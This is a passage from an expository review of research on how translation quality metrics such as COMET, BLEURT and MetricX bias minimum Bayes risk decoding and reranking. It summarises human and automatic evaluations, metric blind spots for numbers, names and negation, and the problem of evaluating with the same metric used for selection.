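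*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) shows the pattern expected from metric bias. The researchers used MBR to select from 256 English–German candidates, with a different utility metric each time, and scored the results against human references. The table gives the change from their baseline without MBR, in points on each metric's own scale.

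| Utility metric | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 |

Each metric's score rises most when that metric is used to select the translations. The COMET score rises by 8.0 points when COMET is the utility metric, but by only 2.0 when BLEURT is. This difference does not show how much of the 8.0 points is bias, because COMET might select better translations than BLEURT, and BLEU might fall because the selected translations use good wording that differs from the reference. Only human ratings can distinguish a real improvement from an overestimate.

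### What selection does to an imperfect score

Simple arithmetic shows how a score can rise much faster than quality. The numbers in this part are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus the metric's error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 128 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.59 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 128 candidates scores about 2.59 × 1.41 ≈ 3.7 above the average candidate. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of this lead. The selected candidate is therefore about 1.8 better than the average candidate, and the metric's error adds another 1.8 or so to its score.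 With an error-free metric, the selected candidate would be about 2.6 better than average.

| Candidates | Lead in score | Lead in quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A larger pool increases the overestimate, but it also increases quality. As long as the error is pure noise of this kind, selection does not make the translation worse than an average sample.

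Most systems shouldn't be compared with an average sample, though, because they would otherwise use greedy decoding or beam search, which usually do better than a single random draw. Suppose the greedy translation is 2.0 better than the average candidate. The metric did not select it, so on average its score is also 2.0 above the mean. Replacing it with the best-scoring of 128 candidates raises the score by 1.7 but lowers the quality by 0.2. An evaluation with the same metric would show a large improvement, even though the reader would receive a slightly worse translation.

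The outcome depends on how accurate the metric is within the pool. In this model, the gain in quality is 2.59 times the correlation between score and quality. When quality and error have equal spread, that correlation is 0.71 and the gain is about 1.8. Agrawal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 for COMET on translations of the same source, which would reduce the gain to about 1.2. Their figure is a rank correlation from different systems, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that greedy output would not need to be exceptionally good to beat the selected candidate.

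Real metrics also make systematic errors, which can lead to a choice that is worse than an average sample. Suppose that one candidate in 500 has a serious defect that the metric does not detect. Its quality is 3 below average, but the metric scores it 6 above average, which will usually be the highest score in the pool. Searching a larger pool then makes a bad choice more likely, because the chance that the pool contains such a candidate rises from 1.6% with 8 candidates to about 23% with 128 and about 87% with 1,024.

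MBR averages a candidate's scores over several pseudo-references, which reduces errors that differ from one pseudo-reference to the next. When Soetedjo and colleagues used chrF as the utility metric, the selected translations scored 73.6 on COMET with four pseudo-references and 75.7 with 256, compared with 75.1 for the baseline. But if a metric overrates a candidate against every pseudo-reference, the average will also be too high.

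### Human ratings of older translation models

In 2021, Freitag and colleagues gave MBR its first strong support from professional raters. They sampled 1,000 candidates per sentence from a model with 375 million parameters, trained only for translation between English and German. Nine professional translators marked errors according to MQM. From English into German, beam search had an average error score of 2.03. MBR with the two versions of BLEURT reduced this to 1.57 and 1.66, both statistically significant improvements. Other utility metrics did worse, with scores of 1.86 for BLEU, 2.14 for chrF, and 2.45 for YiSi, which compares words by their vector representations. From German into English, the second version of BLEURT reduced the error score from 0.35 to 0.27, but Freitag and colleagues do not mark this difference as significant.

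The study also contains a clear case of metric bias. For English–German, the newer BLEURT gave the translations it had selected an average score of 79.0, higher than both beam search (71.6) and a professional human translation (75.6). The raters agreed that the selected translations were better than beam search, but they rated the human translation better still, with an error score of 0.39 compared with 1.66 for the selected ones.

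In two smaller tests in the study, selecting translations by metric lowered their human ratings. Three professional translators rated English–German translations from 0 to 6. When the candidates came from a weaker model with 93 million parameters, MBR raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. QE reranking also lowered ratings, even with candidates from the stronger model. Beam search was rated 4.47, while reranking with two versions of COMET-QE, an early QE metric, was rated 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the selected translations contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the cause was the plain samples in the pool, some of which already had these problems.

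*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* tested COMET-QE on cleaner candidate pools, produced by beam search or a narrow form of nucleus sampling, and the results were again poor. Annotators rated translations from four models from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). An asterisk marks a rating significantly better than beam search's.

| Method | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
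|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Weighted reranking, tuned for COMET | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Weighted reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

Compared with beam search, reranking with COMET-QE raised the COMET score on all four tests but lowered the average human rating on all four, although the drop was negligible for the small English–German model. The contrast was greatest for English–Russian, where COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621 and the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. Of all five methods, the combination of weighted reranking followed by MBR had both the highest COMET score and the highest human rating.

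A second evaluation of the two large models used MQM, with scores converted so that higher is better. For English–Russian, reranking with COMET-QE lowered the score from 79.78 to 76.25 and raised the number of critical errors from 49 to 80. Weighted reranking raised the score to 85.97, MBR to 83.65, and the two in sequence to 86.78, with 40 to 45 critical errors each. The improvement with MBR alone was not statistically significant. For English–German, only weighted reranking scored above beam search, but not significantly.

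The weighted reranker also uses COMET-QE, but as one of several features, so a candidate that only COMET-QE overrates is less likely to be chosen. MBR uses a single metric too, yet it did much better than the single QE metric, perhaps because a strange translation scores poorly when compared with the other candidates.

### Human ratings of LLM translations

By 2024, both translation models and metrics were much stronger. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran the largest human test of selection with single metrics. They drew 128 candidates per segment from Google's LLM Gemini 1.0 Pro by epsilon sampling. The six language pairs were Chinese to English and English to German, Hindi, Malayalam, Swahili and Hausa. Raters marked MQM errors in the translations of 400 segments per pair, on a scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The same rater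 scored all the translations of a given segment, so a strict or lenient rater affected every method equally.

The study tested eight single metrics, some of them only on the languages that they were built for, which makes 24 combinations of metric and language pair. Selection with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. Four combinations were significantly worse:

- MBR with MetricX, from Chinese into English
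- MBR with IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages, from English into Malayalam
- QE reranking with MetricX-QE, from English into Malayalam
- QE reranking with AfriCOMET-QE, a metric for African languages, from English into Swahili

Chance is unlikely to explain all four, because 24 tests at the 5% level would produce, on average, fewer than one false result in the harmful direction. Yet other neural metrics had rated these translations as significantly better than the greedy ones. In the same study, selecting translations with a combination of several metrics did beat greedy decoding.

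Kovacs and colleagues also compared the metrics with their human ratings. Most of the rated translations had already been selected using one of the metrics, so this comes close to testing the third premise. Kendall's tau between MetricX and the human ratings was 0.25 from Chinese into English and 0.07 from English into German. The best single metric from Chinese into English, XCOMET-XL, reached 0.34. The scores still carry some information about quality at the top of the pool, but very little for English–German.

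They suggest that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent. Greedy output from a modern LLM is already fluent, and raters in this study judged it better than the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. There is less fluency left to gain, so any loss of accuracy matters more. The results for Chinese user reviews fit this account well. MBR with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet, but MBR with MetricX selected a fluent translation that says the item is out of stock.

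This explanation is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence is against it. In English–German user reviews, MBR with MetricX reduced accuracy errors from 2.32 to 0.89. The older gains also included accuracy as well as fluency. In the English–German test by Freitag and colleagues, MBR reduced major mistranslations from 70 to 58 and major omissions from 18 to 7, although the number of terms that did not suit the context fell the most, from 151 to 98. Kovacs and colleagues also suggest that accuracy suffers because MBR with MetricX does not use the source. But two of the four harmful combinations used QE metrics, which compare the candidate with the source.

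The study's main weakness is that only one person rated each translation. The comparison between methods is fair for each segment, but it is unknown how closely a second rater would have agreed. Random disagreement would mostly average out over 400 segments, but a rater's consistent habits, such as treating every free translation as inaccurate, would still affect the results.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They translated from English into Japanese with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open LLMs, and used the QE metric CometKiwi-22 to select the best of 1,024 samples. Four bilingual annotators marked errors in 50 segments per model size and rated each segment's overall quality from 0 to 100.

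| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection improved the average rating for all five models, and the largest model's result, 73.5, was slightly above the human reference. The gains of five or six points for the two largest models are less certain than the others, because the sample had only fifty segments and Tan and colleagues report no significance tests. The consistent improvement is still good evidence that selection by CometKiwi-22 beats taking a random sample in this language pair.

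Tan and colleagues' experiment with Icelandic, a language that these models handle poorly, resembles the rare-defect case in the illustrative arithmetic. As the number of candidates grew, scores on all the neural metrics rose, but chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest. They traced the fall to translations that switched into other languages, such as Chinese. They had no human ratings for Icelandic, but a translation partly in Chinese is plainly a failure for an Icelandic reader.

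### Why the human evaluations disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, and the baseline is probably the most important difference.

| Study | Model | Selection | Compared with | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | Translation model, 375 million parameters | MBR with BLEURT, 1,000 candidates | Beam search | Better into German, no significant difference into English |
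| *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* | Four translation models | Reranking with COMET-QE | Beam search | Lower average on all four |
| *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* | Four translation models | MBR with COMET | Beam search | Better with the two small models, no significant difference with the two large ones |
| Kovacs and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Eight single metrics, 128 candidates | Greedy decoding | No general improvement, 4 of 24 combinations worse |
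| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, five sizes | Reranking with CometKiwi-22, 1,024 candidates | One random sample | Higher average at all five sizes |

Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with a single random sample, drawn at a temperature of 1.0 with only the least likely tokens removed. Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy output, which is harder to beat. Both results can be true. In the illustrative arithmetic, the selected candidate was 1.8 better than a random one and 0.2 worse than the greedy one. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain in Japanese would remain in a comparison with greedy decoding, the alternative most developers face.

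The strength of the translation model also matters, but the results are mixed. The gains in Japanese were much smaller for the larger models, which fits Kovacs and colleagues' view that selection helps less when the ordinary output is already good. But Freitag and colleagues found that MBR failed with their weaker model, and selection went wrong with most of the Qwen2.5 models in Icelandic. A weak model leaves more room for improvement but also adds more bad candidates to the pool. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the system generates the candidates. The small models in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* gained from MBR with candidates from beam search, whereas the weaker model in the 2021 study used plain samples.

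A better metric could explain why QE reranking succeeded in Japanese with CometKiwi-22 after the older COMET-QE had failed in Russian, German and French. But in the study by Kovacs and colleagues, two newer metrics, MetricX-QE and AfriCOMET-QE, both did harm.

The rating methods also differ in how much weight they give to errors and fluency. MQM penalises major errors heavily, so a fluent translation with a single wrong fact scores badly. The annotators of the Japanese translations also marked errors, but they then chose the overall score themselves, so fluency could count for more. Nobody has rated the same selected translations with both methods, so the size of this effect is unknown.

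No human evaluation of metric-guided decoding appears to have been published in 2026 as of early October. Garcia Gilabert et al. and Soetedjo et al. measured their gains with automatic metrics, so their results cannot settle a question about metric bias. None of the human evaluations described here rated all three of the greedy translation, a random sample and the selected translation from the same LLM. With several raters per translation, that comparison would show how much of the gain over a random sample could be had from greedy decoding alone, which takes a fraction of the computation.

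## Errors that metrics overlook

A blind spot is a kind of translation error that a metric penalises too little or not at all. It favours the same kind of mistake every time, whereas random scoring noise mostly cancels out over many sentences. If a metric barely penalises a wrong year, a candidate with the wrong year and slightly smoother wording can outscore the correct one in any sentence that contains a year.

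A metric can detect an error but penalize it too lightly to keep it out of the final translation. The candidates in a pool differ in many ways at once, and harmless differences in wording also affect their scores. If a candidate's wording raises its score by more than a wrong year lowers it, the decoder can select that candidate.

### Using MBR decoding to find blind spots

Researchers can also use MBR decoding to test a metric. The metric selects a translation of each sentence from a large pool of candidates, and the researchers count the errors in the selected translations. A high count alone is weak evidence against the metric, because the pool may be full of such errors. But if a second metric selects translations with fewer wrong numbers from the same pool, the first metric gives numbers too little weight.

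Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to test the COMET metric. They trained one translation model for each direction between German and English and drew 100 plain samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. In one German sentence, a musician leaves his band in 1970, but MBR with COMET selected a translation that says 1980. In another, the name of Algeria's President Tebboune became "Tebboene". They noticed several such errors in cases where most of the samples had the right number or name.

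They then counted matches automatically, comparing numbers in the translation with the source and people's names with a human reference. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a translation omits a number or name or adds an extra one. A perfect match scores 100.

| Decoding method | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
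| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET, trained on direct assessments | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, trained on MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The scores for names are low partly because the automatic method is crude. Even a second human translation scored only 73.7 and 77.7. For numbers, the method counts "fifteen" as a mismatch for "15", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked every mismatch in the MBR output by hand. The rate of real errors was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the first version of COMET and 16.6% with the version trained on MQM, even though MQM ratings are more careful human ratings.

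Beam search did best on all four measures, but it doesn't use the same pool, so part of its lead may come from the poor quality of plain samples. Comparing COMET with BLEU and chrF++ is fairer, and COMET still did worse on numbers in both directions.

### What a wrong digit costs

Amrhein and Sennrich also measured the penalty directly by changing one detail in a human translation and recording how far its average COMET score against the 100 samples fell. From English into German, replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.011 on average. Replacing one letter in a random noun lowered it by 0.180, although most readers would understand the misspelled word and few would notice the wrong digit. Across all the edits, in both translation directions, the average drop was 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns.

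The COMET scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A wrong number lowers the score by less than this difference between two acceptable wordings, so phrasing that COMET scores higher can easily offset the error.

Poor pseudo-references explain only part of this. When two human translations replaced the samples, all the penalties grew, but the average penalty was still 0.068 for numbers, against 0.360 for nouns. In an earlier WMT test, COMET mostly scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers. The two findings are compatible, because COMET can lower its score for a wrong number and still give the error too little weight when the candidates also differ in other ways.

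Training the metric on more examples of such errors is the obvious remedy, but it only partly worked when Amrhein and Sennrich tried it. They added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to some 640,000 original examples and lowered the human rating of each altered translation by a fixed amount. With the largest deduction, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to the same change in a noun, but it still lowered its score too little for a substituted digit. MBR decoding with the retrained metric scored higher than before on all four measures in the table, but still lower than beam search on each. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-R, the language model COMET is built on, represents different numbers in much the same way, and that a little extra training can't undo this.

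These error rates come from two early versions of COMET, one language pair and translation models that were modest even in 2022, so they should not be applied to current systems. The relative size of the penalties is the more lasting result, and newer studies have examined it in other metrics.

### Names, negation and omissions in newer metrics

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) kept the machine translation fixed and put errors into the human reference. This is relevant to MBR, whose pseudo-references are often wrong too. The benchmark has 705 segments each for English into German, Chinese and Korean. The table shows how far the average scores of two strong learned metrics fell. XCOMET-XXL scores run from 0 to 1 and MetricX-24-XXL scores from 0 to 25, so the columns cannot be compared.

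| Change to the reference | Fall in XCOMET-XXL | Fall in MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, lowest of three levels | 0.214 | 6.19 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0.123 | 7.23 |
| Whole reference in a third language | 0.176 | 0.78 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.073 | 1.16 |
| Names swapped | 0.060 | 1.18 |

Both metrics usually penalize a reversed negation. The score rose instead of falling in only 7% of segments with XCOMET-XXL and 4% with MetricX-24-XXL. *Omnilingual MT* likewise found, in a manual comparison, that automatic metrics matched human judgment on obvious hallucinations and on translations with the opposite meaning. But the penalty is small, and MetricX-24-XXL penalizes typing errors about five times as heavily, even though turning "the drug improved symptoms" into "the drug did not improve symptoms" is far more dangerous than misspelling it. The comparison isn't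 quite fair, since the lowest level of typing errors already affects about 30% of the reference.

Adding a sentence to the reference gives some evidence about how metrics treat omissions. The translation then looked incomplete, and both metrics lowered its score sharply. MBR is therefore likely to give a candidate a lower score if it omits a sentence that most of the other candidates contain. But the source didn't contain the added sentence either, so a metric that compared the translation with the source properly would have ignored it. The test also doesn't cover small omissions, such as a missing "only" or "up to", which can change an instruction just as much.

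Kim and colleagues emphasise names. When they made the smallest change, the score rose in 38% of segments with XCOMET-XXL and 30% with MetricX-24-XXL. However, this part of the data looks wrong, because swapping names raised the chrF score by an average of 43 points out of 100. Changing a name or two in an otherwise identical reference cannot increase its overlap with the translation that much. The rise was also larger when fewer names changed. Comparing two nearly identical texts would produce this pattern, so the altered references may not have been compared with the same translations as the clean ones. Until someone explains the chrF result, the learned metrics' figures for names are also doubtful.

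There is other evidence that names remain difficult. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) cites work by Avramidis and Macketanz, who tested metrics on German and English sentences built around particular linguistic problems. Even strong metrics could struggle with names, terminology, dates and units of measurement. There is less recent evidence on plain numbers, and there seems to be no test of the newest metrics as direct as the 2022 digit test.

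### Length, fluency and the location of errors

The same mistake can lower a metric's score by different amounts depending on the length of the text. When Kim and colleagues replaced German references with ones in another language, the XCOMET-XXL score was 0.83 for the shortest segments, close to the score with a clean reference, and 0.24 for the longest. The change had little effect on MetricX-24-XXL scores at any length. Both metrics use language models that represent many languages together, which probably makes them less sensitive to text in the wrong language. This would also explain why the translations into Icelandic that switched to Chinese still scored well on neural metrics.

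In *Omnilingual MT*, the metrics were poor at detecting problems that spanned a paragraph, and they tended to overrate literal translations. BLEU has a length bias, and earlier work by Müller and Sennrich found that MBR with BLEU passes this bias on to the translations it selects.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* reports broader problems found with challenge sets, which are test sets designed to expose particular weaknesses. Metrics still scored fluent text too highly when it was irrelevant to the source, and their scores were unstable on poor or unusual translations. Large pools of samples contain many such translations.

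Metrics are also bad at locating errors. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best automatic systems at WMT25 reached an F1 of 9–13% when marking the exact characters that were wrong, compared with 47% for human annotators. The measure is strict even for humans, because two careful people often mark different words for the same mistake.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports better results for newer LLMs prompted to mark errors. A human annotator had a recall of 65.3% for severe errors, while eight LLMs ranged from 62.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 74.7% for GPT-5.4. If this holds elsewhere, the best evaluators now find severe errors about as often as one person does. But running a large LLM on every candidate costs much more than running COMET, and human-level recall still leaves about a third of severe errors unmarked. The next WMT conference,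 on 28–29 October, includes a new task on recognising translations that contain no errors (WMT, 2026).

### The seller who had not shipped yet

The out-of-stock error in the study by Kovacs and colleagues shows how differently metrics can score the same false statement. A Chinese customer writes that they phoned the next day to ask whether an item had shipped. The following sentence, 卖家说还没,下午才能发, means that the seller said it hadn't shipped yet but could ship in the afternoon. MBR with XCOMET-XXL and MBR with MetricX selected the same false translation, in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet.

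The table shows the scores of five translations. For MetricX and MetricX-QE, lower is better. The three reference-based metrics score each translation against the human reference.

| Selected by | Main statement | Accuracy error points | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | MetricX-QE | CometKiwi23-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | "Not yet" | 0 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
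| MetricX, XCOMET-XXL | Not in stock yet | 10 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| COMET-22 | "Not yet" | 0 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| MetricX-QE | Hadn't shipped it | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | Not ready yet | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

MetricX scored the false translation best, but only 0.005 ahead of "not ready yet". XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score and every other candidate in the table at least 0.997, so it hardly distinguished between them. CometKiwi23-XXL gave the false translation a clearly low score. COMET-22 also scored it low, but gave the same score to the translation selected with MetricX-QE, which the rater found free of errors. MetricX-QE scored the greedy translation slightly better than the false one, but scored COMET-22's choice, which had only a minor fluency error, worse than both.

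Ten points correspond to two major accuracy errors. A customer who reads "not in stock" has clearly received wrong information about the order, but the total is less certain because the rater was inconsistent. The rater marked "this afternoon" as well as words from the statement about stock, but left "this afternoon" unmarked in another translation of the same sentence. The rater also gave "it was not ready yet" no accuracy points and "it is not yet ready" five. With a single rater, such inconsistencies go uncorrected.

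### How a shared false detail wins

Kovacs and colleagues did not give MetricX the source when they used it for MBR. They suggest that a fluent hallucination (a statement with no basis in the source) can therefore be selected if many samples share it, as the repeated 5 p.m. was in the meeting example.

A little algebra shows that the false samples don't even need to be a majority. Let p be the share of pseudo-references that contain the false detail, and let d be the metric's penalty when a candidate and a pseudo-reference disagree about it. A candidate with the false detail disagrees with the remaining share, 1 − p, and loses (1 − p)d on average. A correct candidate loses pd. If the false candidate also gains s from smoother wording, it wins when

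s > (1 − 2p)d

If 30% of the samples contain the false detail and the penalty is 0.05, a translation with that detail needs an advantage in wording of just over 0.02 to win. If the metric is less sensitive to the error and the penalty is only 0.01, just over 0.004 is enough. Once half the samples are wrong, any advantage is enough. This can explain how "1980" won against a majority of samples with the right year. COMET's penalty for a wrong digit was tiny, and differences in wording affected the score much more.

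Kovacs and colleagues don't report how many of the 128 samples mentioned stock, so it is unclear how much shared hallucination contributed to the "not in stock" translation. MetricX also ranked the translation first when it used the human reference, where no other sample could support the false detail, so the metric's weakness would have been a problem even without shared hallucination. XCOMET-XXL selected the same translation even though it takes the source text as input.

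### Whether reading the source solves the problem

With a QE metric, a candidate's score does not rise because other candidates in the pool share its false detail. The false candidate is selected only if its advantage in wording exceeds the metric's penalty for that detail. In the seller example, MetricX-QE and CometKiwi23-XXL each selected a translation in which the rater marked no errors.

But a QE metric can only use what the source segment contains. The Chinese sentence means "not yet" and leaves out what had not happened, which is given in the customer's question just before it. "Not in stock yet" could be guessed from that sentence alone. Kovacs and colleagues selected translations one segment at a time, while their raters saw the surrounding document.

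The human ratings also give little reason to think that QE metrics are safer. The table shows average accuracy error points (lower is better) for the two language pairs that Kovacs and colleagues broke down by type of text.

| Text | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | MetricX-QE | CometKiwi23-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.65 | 1.63 | 2.14 | 1.63 |
| English–German user reviews | 2.32 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 1.96 |
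| English–German social media | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| English–German speech | 1.77 | 2.44 | 1.66 | 2.13 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.03 | 3.21 | 3.39 | 3.36 |
| Chinese–English user reviews | 1.23 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.38 | 2.19 | 2.46 | 1.38 |

Selection with MetricX-QE produced more accuracy errors than greedy decoding in five of the seven rows, and more than MBR with MetricX in five, even though MetricX does not use the source. Each row covers only part of the 400 segments per language pair, and the study marks none of the differences between MetricX-QE and greedy decoding as significant. Still, if using the source prevented accuracy errors, the QE columns should show fewer of them.

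*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) examined whether translations were good enough for a later task, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. COMET-QE scores correlated only weakly with success on the task, and the metric didn't adequately capture errors in names and negation. COMET-QE is an old metric, so newer ones may do better. The 2022 experiments showed a similar weakness, since decoding with COMET selected wrong numbers even though the metric's input always included the source sentence with the correct number.

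Combining metrics helps when they miss different errors, but it cannot reveal an error that none of them reacts to. In the seller example, Kovacs and colleagues also selected a translation with all the metrics together, and this avoided the false statement about stock because CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET-22 had scored it low. Two metrics from one family gave less protection. Filtering with MetricX-QE and then applying MBR with MetricX led to "it is not yet ready", the version that lowered accuracy by five points. Kim and colleagues tried using disagreement between XCOMET-XXL and its QE counterpart as a warning sign. This worked well for untranslated text and unrelated sentences but was no better than chance for swapped names, although the doubts about their name data apply here too.

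## Judging a system with the metric that shaped its output

A metric that fails to detect an error when selecting a translation can miss the same error when evaluating the result. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for cases where developers use the same metric, or related metrics, both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it.

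They write an ordinary evaluation as

q̂ = M(x, h(x), r)

where x is the source text, h(x) the system's translation, r the human reference, M the metric and q̂ the resulting estimate of quality. If a metric M′ helped to determine the translation, the estimate becomes

q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Interference occurs when M′ is the same metric as M or shares errors with it. Direct interference comes from a metric that chooses among finished outputs at translation time, as in MBR decoding and QE reranking. In indirect interference, the metric has influenced the model's weights θ, for example by selecting its training data:

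q̂ = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r)

Metric interference is a flaw in the evaluation procedure, whereas metric bias is the overestimate that the flaw can hide. In the 2021 experiment, BLEURT scored its own selections above a professional translation. Using BLEURT for that comparison was the interference, and the undeserved part of the score was the bias. Interference can occur without bias, because a perfect metric could select and evaluate the same translations without overestimating them. If people evaluate the output instead, there is no interference, but the reader still receives a translation that the metric overrated.

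### What happens to the scores

Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a translation LLM, to test direct interference on the WMT 2023 test sets for English-German and English-Chinese, in both directions. The model produced 20 candidates per text by epsilon sampling, and MBR selected one of them. The table shows some of the English-to-Chinese results. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX |
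|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

MBR with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. According to a published conversion, if one system leads another by more than one COMET point, people would prefer it over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues, who cite this conversion, think the figure is too high when COMET has also selected the translations.

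The other metrics gave conflicting results on whether the translations improved. XCOMET and MetricX scored them higher than the greedy output, while chrF and BLEURT scored them lower. An evaluator could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which metric they chose. Only in this language pair did selecting with COMET lower the BLEURT score and selecting with BLEURT lower the COMET score. In the other three, selecting with either metric also raised the other's score. The pattern was similar with 50 candidates and with the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

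To find out what interference adds, Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on the small model's greedy output. One was to switch to the larger model and keep greedy decoding, so that no metric selected the translations. The other was to keep the small model and add MBR with COMET. They measured how much each change moved every text's COMET and chrF scores.

With the larger model, the two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. With MBR they agreed on about 63%, and for about a third of the texts COMET scored the new translation higher while chrF scored the old one higher. COMET tended to rise even where chrF stayed the same. Interference can't explain all of the disagreement in that third, since the metrics also disagreed, in one direction or the other, on up to 30% of the texts when only the model changed.

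chrF may also be wrong, since it penalises good paraphrases. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked for the same distortion in human ratings from WMT 2024. They compared Tower-v2-70B with COMET-based MBR, and separately GPT-4, with four systems that had not used COMET. COMET scores were again too high relative to human scores for the system that used MBR. This is better evidence than the comparison with chrF, but it is less well controlled. GPT-4 and Tower are different models, and COMET might have overrated Tower's translations even without MBR.

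### Filtering data and selecting with LLM judges

Indirect interference had a weaker effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small general LLM, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They selected the examples either at random or by taking the 80,000 that scored best on one of three QE metrics. The selected sets hardly overlapped. The results below are again from English into Chinese, and lower MetricX-QE scores are better.

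| Training examples chosen by | CometKiwi | XCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| XCOMET-QE | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Each QE metric gave its best score to the model trained on data that metric had selected. But most of the other metrics also rated the models trained on filtered data above the one trained on randomly selected data, so filtering probably did improve the translations. The interference mainly makes it hard to tell which filter is best.

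Even that effect is less general than Pombal and colleagues suggest. In the other three language pairs, XCOMET-QE and MetricX-QE both gave better scores to the model trained on CometKiwi's selection than to the models trained on their own selections. CometKiwi may have been the best filter, in which case most of the scores reflected a real difference in quality despite the interference.

LLM judges are also open to interference. For translation from Chinese into English, Pombal and colleagues ran MBR with two language models built to evaluate text, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Selecting with Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with InstructScore improved the InstructScore result from −6.07 to −4.86 but lowered COMET to 81.00. Both judges are small and old by current standards, so the experiment can't show how large the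 effect would be with a current one.

### Evaluating with a different metric

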